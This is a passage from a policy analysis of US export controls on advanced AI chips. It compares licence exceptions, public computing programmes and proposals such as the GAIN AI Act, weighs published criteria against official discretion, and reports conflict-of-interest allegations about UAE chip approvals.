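The exemption for American organisations could treat neighbouring universities differently. The University of Nottingham's campus near Kuala Lumpur has a British parent, so its supplier needs a licence, but a supplier to an American university's campus next door might not. BIS refers to "companies" headquartered in the United States, while Morrison Foerster refers more broadly to American consignees and end users, so the American university would have to ask whether it qualifies.

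A laboratory might manage with powerful gaming cards instead. An older licence exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers controlled chips not designed or marketed for data centres. It applied to groups D:1 and D:4 until the Diffusion Rule extended it to most of the world. Malaysia is in neither group. If BIS restored the old scope in November without adding the five countries, a Malaysian laboratory could need a licence for a card that an Egyptian laboratory could buy without a licence.

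Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* also lists a "Medical Devices" exception, but it does not cover AI chips, so a hospital could not use it to obtain them. BIS wrote it for low-technology medical goods going to Russia, Belarus and occupied parts of Ukraine.

### Whether a public purpose counts

Officials may favor the Penang hospital, since they consider the end use of any licensed item. But none of the main chip rules makes research, health care or safety testing a ground for approval.

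The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often mentioned public benefits. In the Diffusion Rule, it argued that approved organisations abroad should be able to get large quantities of chips because of benefits such as better access to health care, climate modelling and personalised tutors. But the rule did not make a hospital or climate laboratory more likely to be approved. The January 2026 certifications for sales to China concern American supply, security and forbidden users. When BIS announced the November rule, it mentioned "legitimate commercial purposes" but not public ones.

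BIS exempts only one use, commercial recommendation, from its control on renting chips to Chinese companies. A data centre in Japan needs a licence to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese hospital company for screening scans for cancer, but not to a Chinese shopping app for choosing which shoes to show its customers. BIS justifies the exemption by the low security risk of recommender systems, not their value to society. The same reasoning might cover a model that reads X-rays, though probably not one that designs proteins.

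Safety testing gets no special treatment either. Singapore is one of the five newly licensed countries, and suppliers to its AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, face the same requirement as suppliers to a start-up.

The American AI Exports Program comes closest to a public-interest policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), its packages can include applications for health care, education and agriculture. But the chips in a package for rural clinics in Indonesia would need the same licence as chips for any other non-American buyer there.

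### Renting instead of buying

Defenders of the controls can reply that the hospital can rent chips instead of owning them, from an American cloud company in Johor or Singapore, without a licence of its own. The November control on renting covers customers from China and similar countries. The hospital could also use a finished model over the internet. BIS stressed in the Diffusion Rule that it was placing no new restrictions on applications and programming interfaces.

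Renting makes sense for a single project. If the X-ray model takes 31,680 chip-hours to train, or about three weeks on 64 chips, the hospital would pay about $95,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Buying the chips would cost $1.92 million, and most of them might sit idle afterward.

If the hospital shared the machines with a university and they ran steadily for four years, owning them would probably be cheaper than renting, even with the added cost of electricity, repairs and staff. Renting 64 chips continuously would cost about $1.68 million a year, so the rent would exceed the price of the chips in about 14 months.

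Some needs are hard to meet with rented chips at any price. A health ministry may forbid patient records from leaving the country or a public building. Researchers who study how chips fail, or how to detect tampering with them, need physical access to the hardware. A renter also depends on its provider. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under EU sanctions, and restored them after Nayara sued. A public hospital is unlikely to be sanctioned, but its government may still worry about depending on a foreign company's legal decisions.

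Renting therefore meets many public needs but not all of them, and it does little for a university that can't afford $95,000.

### Public computing programmes

Some governments give researchers computing time free or at a discount, and they publish much more about how they choose recipients. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation leads the programme, which combines public supercomputers with resources from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Britain's AI Research Resource is built around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and participating countries, offers time on its supercomputers through centres called AI Factories. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises chips that users rent from private providers.

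| Programme | Who can apply | How it judges requests | Scale by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | US researchers and teachers, and some small companies with federal grants | Reviewers consider the project's fit, its readiness and the amount requested | Several hundred projects |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers, small companies and public bodies | Mainly technical checks for small requests, with fuller review for large ones | About 6,500 chips |
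| EuroHPC AI Factories | Companies and researchers in the EU and participating countries | Quick checks for small requests, expert evaluation for large ones | 19 AI Factories |
| IndiaAI Mission | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Eligibility checks, and expert selection for large model projects | About 38,000 chips |

The British and Indian programmes together had about 44,500 chips, fewer than BIS approved for Alibaba alone.

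These programmes can openly favour a public purpose. NAIRR devoted its first call to safe and trustworthy AI, and the British government promised its AI Security Institute priority access to the national machines. India wants models that work in Indian languages. By September 2025 it had chosen 12 developers from about 500 proposals and announced the first, Sarvam AI, would get 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months.

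NAIRR posts a summary of each project, including the researcher's institution and the machines allocated. EuroHPC also lists its awards. Outsiders generally can't see reviewers' scores or rejected proposals, and a criterion such as "impact" gives reviewers a lot of discretion. New applicants can still read about the projects that succeeded before them, whereas chip exporters normally can't see which earlier applications were approved.

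#### An application to EuroHPC

Take an invented start-up in Lisbon that wants to train the same X-ray model. Under the access rules that EuroHPC published in 2025, its route depends mainly on how much time it needs:

| Route | Chip-hours | Target for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Up to 5,000 | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

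The start-up doesn't yet know how much time to ask for, so it begins with a small Playground award. In a test on eight chips, the model takes 12 hours to go through a tenth of the images, which is 96 chip-hours. All the images would take 960. The start-up expects to need 30 passes, and adds 10% for failed runs:

960 × 30 × 1.1 = 31,680 chip-hours

That fits the Fast Lane. The start-up shows that it is an eligible European company, describes the project and submits the test results to support its estimate. A reviewer can check the arithmetic and question assumptions such as the need for 30 passes.

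A model that took twice as long to train would need 63,360 chip-hours, so the start-up would have to use the Large Scale route. Experts would judge the quality of the idea, its likely impact and the plan for carrying it out. The start-up could still lose to a better proposal, but it would know the criteria beforehand and roughly when to expect an answer.

### From merit to risk

Export officials at BIS could easily copy some of this. They could set short deadlines for reviewing small orders and longer ones for large orders, and ask buyers to support their estimates of how much computing they need with test results. A good estimate can also help officials spot possible diversion. If a hospital's test shows that it needs 64 chips for three weeks, officials have reason to question an order for 2,000.

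Ranking proposals by merit would be less useful to BIS. EuroHPC has limited computing time to give away, so it must decide whether an X-ray model deserves it more than a weather model. BIS can license both, and it mainly needs to know whether either buyer will misuse the chips or pass them on. An excellent research proposal wouldn't rule out either risk, because a smuggler could hire someone to write one.

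Applicants with more merit can also pose more risk. A laboratory that develops vaccines may do very valuable work and train a biological model that worries security officials. Universities pose risks because they have open networks, visiting researchers and partners abroad. BIS has put several Chinese universities on the Entity List for their military links, and a Malaysian university might collaborate with one of them without considering export controls.

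The public programmes avoid much of this problem by accepting only applicants from their own or partner countries, so a university in Bolivia can't use any of the four. Because they also keep the machines, EuroHPC can close the Lisbon start-up's account the same day if the company turns out to be a front, whereas BIS can't switch off 64 chips in Penang. An export office therefore has good reason to be more cautious than a research funder, even about a small order.

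A narrow exemption could limit the damage from a mistake. BIS could let accredited universities and public hospitals in the five countries each receive up to 202 H200s a year, the number above which exporters had to notify BIS under the old exception. Each institution would buy directly from an approved supplier, register the chips' serial numbers and agree not to resell them. BIS would need to check accreditation with the host government, because a hundred sham laboratories could otherwise obtain 20,200 chips a year. Universities and hospitals can propose a similar exemption while the November rule is open for comment.

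## Published criteria or official discretion

A fixed allowance for universities and hospitals would require BIS to accept any buyer that met the published test. The government has kept much more freedom to choose buyers for larger sales. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, writes that the November 2026 rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "wide discretion" over which buyers need more safeguards.

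### The case for discretion

In *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), the US Supreme Court considered whether judges could review the president's choice of airlines for overseas routes. Awarding an air route is a bit like approving a chip buyer, because the government picks which company may do something valuable abroad, partly for diplomatic reasons. Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the majority that such decisions "involve large elements of prophecy" and draw on intelligence reports that "are not and ought not to be published to the world".

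Jackson was explaining why courts should not review these decisions. His reasoning does not show that officials should keep the standard secret. The airline law had a published standard, "public convenience and necessity", though it was very vague.

Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, worried that companies design products to fit known limits. In December 2023 she warned chipmakers against redesigning a chip around a limit so that China could still use it for AI: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

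Discretion also helps governments negotiate. In July 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had put the sales "in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to the rare-earth magnets that American factories buy from China. If every Chinese company that passed a published test had already been entitled to buy H20s, the administration could not have offered those sales as part of a deal.

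But a promise is worth less to the buyer if officials can withdraw it at will. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a data centre will offer less for an approval that may lapse in a year. Discretion therefore helps the United States most before a deal is made. After that, clear rules for keeping the approval could make the American side of the bargain more valuable.

### The case for criteria

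The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis made the classic case for binding officials in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), which accepts that governments need discretion but argues that officials should limit their own by publishing their policies, findings, reasons and precedents. Someone refused a benefit could then compare their case with earlier ones. By that standard, the approval of ZTE for H200s despite its past export crimes would be less troubling if BIS had published what ZTE did to regain the agency's trust. Other companies with a bad record would know what to do, and BIS would find it harder to refuse one that had done the same.

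Companies also want to plan, which is why Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute wants public security standards for Gulf data centres.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that precise rules take more work to write than vague standards but less work each time someone applies them, so they are most worthwhile for situations that come up often. On that reasoning, BIS should have exact rules for small orders in Malaysia or Brazil, which could be numerous and similar. It would gain less from an exact rule for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, because it may never see another application like it.

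### Designing chips to fit the limit

Raimondo's worry about known limits came from experience. Under the chip controls of October 2022, BIS restricted a chip only if it had the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because large models need thousands of chips working together.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded both thresholds. Within about a month the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later produced the H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with tests based on TPP and performance density.

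| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB/s) | Restricted under the 2022 rule? | Restricted under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The year between the two rules mattered. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for roughly 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers wrote their software to work around the chips' slower connections.

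Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new rule's thresholds. The lower category of controlled chips started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP was about 1% below the first threshold, and its density was about 2.9. But it could read its memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running trained models. BIS restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, and the administration reversed that decision in the summer.

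Published thresholds encourage companies to design chips just below them, but that isn't always a failure. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, so the 2023 rule still kept a lot of processing power out of China. The A800 was a worse failure because BIS had set one of its two limits on a feature that Nvidia could weaken without slowing the chip's calculations.

BIS closed the A800 gap by publishing a better threshold. Its letter about the H20 was closer to what Raimondo had in mind, because BIS could send it without rewriting the rule for everyone. A government can use both approaches, publishing a threshold that companies can plan around while warning that it will change the threshold if they exploit it.

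Buyers can also stay just under a limit. The remote access rule allows rentals of up to 757 H200s without a licence, so a Chinese company could apparently rent that many from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,570 chips. Catching this would require a limit on each customer's total, and someone to add up rentals across operators that don't share their customer lists.

### Does discretion invite influence?

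Some of the best evidence comes from tariffs. During President Trump's first term, American importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt products from new tariffs on Chinese goods. Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas studied about 7,000 of these requests in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*. They found that companies that had given more to Republican politicians were more likely to win exemptions, while those that had given more to Democrats were less likely.

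The pattern arose even though the Trade Representative had published the factors it would consider. The researchers could find the pattern because the office also posted the requests and its decisions online. Nobody can do a similar study of chip licences, because the refusals are secret.

#### The Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial

The most serious allegations about chip approvals concern the UAE. Four days before President Trump took office in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, signed a deal to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. A company tied to the sheikh received a 49% stake in World Liberty. Weiss (2026) reports in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that World Liberty confirmed the deal after The Wall Street Journal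 revealed it, and that the two people who signed for the sheikh also hold top positions at G42.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* adds that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42's board. Citing press reports, it says the deal paid Trump family entities at least $187 million up front and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, at least $31 million.

A second deal became public in May 2025, the same month as the US-UAE chip agreement. MGX, another company under Sheikh Tahnoon, invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can earn interest on the dollars that back it. The Senate Democrats quote a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family.

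The Democrats list ten decisions since then that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and say these "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. World Liberty calls any link to the administration's actions on chips "100% false". The White House says there are no conflicts of interest because the president's children manage his assets in a trust.

The trust still benefits the president directly, as The New York Times noted in its Pulitzer-winning reporting on World Liberty (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*). Trump has pointed out that conflict of interest laws do not apply to the president. In November 2026 he defended keeping his stake, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

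The Times also investigated whether the chip agreement and the stablecoin deal were connected. It interviewed more than 75 people, according to Common Dreams, and three ethics lawyers told the paper that the deals violated longstanding norms. But the Times found "no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other", as quoted in Mediaite's *NYT Bombshell*. It published the investigation in September 2025, before the sheikh's stake in World Liberty was public.

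The public record now shows that people connected with G42 paid a large sum to a company that benefits the president, and that the administration later gave G42 valuable permissions. It does not show that the money influenced any decision.

A list of favourable decisions can't settle the question, because the administration had other reasons for many of them. One of the ten decisions, dropping the Diffusion Rule, also freed more than a hundred other countries from quotas. The watchdog group CREW compiled a broader list in November 2026, *Trump’s administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners*, which has the same limitation.

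It would be more useful to compare G42 with a similar company, such as Saudi Arabia's Humain, which has no reported stake in World Liberty. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved as many chips for Humain as for G42. That suggests G42 didn't need the investment to get that approval. But the July 2026 rule gave G42 a standing approval that Humain still lacks. The comparison is also imperfect because the Trump Organization has licensing deals with a Saudi developer.

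Published criteria would let outsiders check whether G42 had met the same standard as everyone else. Publication would help less if officials wrote the criteria to suit a favoured company. The Senate Democrats similarly argue that developing a compliance system puts G42 in a position to define security standards that serve its interest in buying chips.

### Five decisions in one approval

Published criteria can cover any of five decisions: whether a company is eligible, how to rank eligible companies if there aren't enough chips, how many chips each one gets, what conditions it must meet, and when to withdraw its approval. Officials could publish rules for some of these decisions and not others.

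Suppose a Thai operator applies for 8,000 H200 chips. A Hong Kong investor owns 20% of the operator, and the operator's customers have signed contracts for 6,000 chips. One of those customers, a reseller, wants 500. A secret informant has told American officials that the reseller works for a Chinese military laboratory. This case and the rules in the table are invented.

| Decision | Published rule | Result for the operator | What stays secret |
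|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | No more than 25% ownership from arms-embargoed countries; no export violations in five years | Eligible | How officials check its owners |
| Ranking | If requests exceed Thailand's allowance, the best security audit comes first | Second of four applicants | The other applicants' audits |
| Quantity | Contracts with accepted customers, plus 10%, rounded down to the nearest 2,000 | 6,000 chips | Which customers officials did not accept |
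| Conditions | A count of serial numbers twice a year; resellers must name their customers | Accepts both | When inspectors will come and which chips they will check |
| Withdrawal | Shipments stop if more than 0.5% of the chips are missing for 30 days | The limit is 30 chips | Tips that lead to an inspection |

The rounding in the quantity rule protects the informant. Without it, the operator would expect 6,600 chips for its 6,000 contracted ones. If BIS quietly left out the reseller, the operator would get

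(6,000 − 500) × 1.1 = 6,050 chips.

The operator could trace the shortfall of 550 to a customer that wanted 500 chips, and guess that this customer had worried the Americans. With rounding, the operator gets 6,000 either way. But if the reseller had wanted 600 chips, the formula would give 5,940 and rounding would cut the award to 4,000, so BIS would need some freedom to adjust the number.

The rule that resellers must name their customers also avoids singling anyone out, because it applies to every reseller. If a reseller lied, however, BIS would need the power to bar it without giving the real reason. BIS could disclose that it has this power and how often it uses it. The published criteria would decide most cases if BIS used secret grounds in two decisions out of a hundred, but not if it used them in sixty.

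A published withdrawal rule has the same weakness as a chip threshold. An operator that knows the limit could sell 30 chips, worth about $900,000 at $30,000 each, without losing its supply. BIS could reduce the temptation by making the operator explain every missing chip and reserving the right to act even when the number missing is below the limit.

### Priority for American buyers

The best-known proposal for ranking buyers is the GAIN AI Act. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. The separate Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), had sponsors from both parties and would have given American buyers the right to buy advanced data centre chips before a seller could export them to China and other countries of concern.

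If Nvidia wanted to sell Alibaba 75,000 H200s, it would have to post a public notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to respond. A start-up in Ohio that asked for 500 of the chips would go ahead of Alibaba, provided it took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.

Nvidia would also have to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American orders for the H200 or for comparable chips made in a similar way
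- it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog, or reducing production capacity for American buyers, in the following 12 months
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

BIS would have to refuse any application without the certification.

The notice would help outsiders check Nvidia's certification, even if it left out Alibaba's name and the price. An American company that Nvidia had told to wait nine months for its chips could see the notice and complain. The January 2026 policy on China has a similar certification about American supply but no public notice, so a false certification would be harder to catch.

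Under the bill, BIS would still choose among Chinese buyers and could refuse Alibaba for any of its usual reasons. The bill expressly gives officials no power to choose among American buyers, so Nvidia would make that choice and could serve Microsoft before a start-up.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor of the bill, said that small businesses and start-ups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", ExecutiveGov reports. Her argument is weaker because the bill would move these companies ahead of Alibaba but not ahead of the American giants, which are probably buying far more of the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill.

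Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act disagree mainly about whether American buyers are short of chips. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compares advanced chips to the jet engines of the American AI industry (MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that it would damage the global market for American chips.

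The bill mostly adds six weeks and some paperwork to each sale, but during a shortage it could work almost like a ban. Unfilled American orders for Blackwell chips could block the sale of H200s to China, because the two come from closely related production lines.

An earlier version, printed in the congressional record that September (U.S. Congress, 2025), went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, except in countries in groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. BIS decides which countries are in those groups, so the exception would have left officials a lot of discretion even though it was a published rule. For example, BIS's decision to move the UAE to A:5 in July 2026 would by itself have exempted the whole country from the bill's licence requirement.

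### Trusted American companies

The GAIN AI Act would also have let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres abroad without certain licences, except in countries of concern. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, had a very similar exemption. Both bills go well beyond the headquarters and reporting tests in BIS's November 2026 exemption. A company would have to:

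- protect its chips physically and against hackers and diversion
- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States
- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of entities based in countries of concern
- pass an annual audit or sign a statement that it complies.

Companies could check some of these criteria themselves, such as the 50% limit on computing power abroad, which matches the Diffusion Rule's limit for American companies with universal approval. But even the ownership test is ambiguous, because it limits what "any entity" from those countries may hold. If two Chinese investors each owned 8%, the company would pass if BIS considered their stakes separately and fail if it added them together.

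BIS would have to consult the public and then publish the detailed standards. Much would depend on how it defined adequate security and whether it required an audit or accepted a signed statement. The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Senate version of the GAIN AI Act also called for "a preference" for chips from factories that support American manufacturing, without specifying its weight. The House text of the GAIN AI Act included no such preference. None of the three required BIS to publish the names of approved companies or its reasons for rejecting others.

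The UAE rule requires G42 to "become" a US company, but these tests would treat it differently. Emirati ownership would not count against it, because the UAE is not a country of concern. But G42 would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, so incorporating there would not be enough if most of its chips were in Abu Dhabi.

A Malaysian or Japanese operator could not qualify for the exemption, however good its security was. Mast's bill would have required BIS to consider "options for securely expanding" the exemption to American allies, but it set no deadline and no criteria for allies to meet.

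### Tiers based on size

Under a tiered system, buyers would have to meet more requirements as their orders grew. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for cloud computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Governments would work with industry to set a threshold of computing power and update it as technology changed. Cloud companies would have to identify customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones, and the government could restrict what those customers did. The threshold and the identity checks would be public, but officials would still have to judge which customers were dangerous.

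The Diffusion Rule was the most complete tiered scheme for chips that BIS has put in its regulations. It published quantities for each tier but left approval for the highest tier to a committee.

The withdrawn draft of March 2026 also had tiers, but for the largest orders it called for investment or security guarantees from the buyer's government. A published investment threshold could reduce favouritism, because a government that had met it could object if BIS asked for more. It would also make approval, which is now negotiated, closer to a sale, and a rich country could meet the threshold much more easily than a poor one with equally secure data centres.
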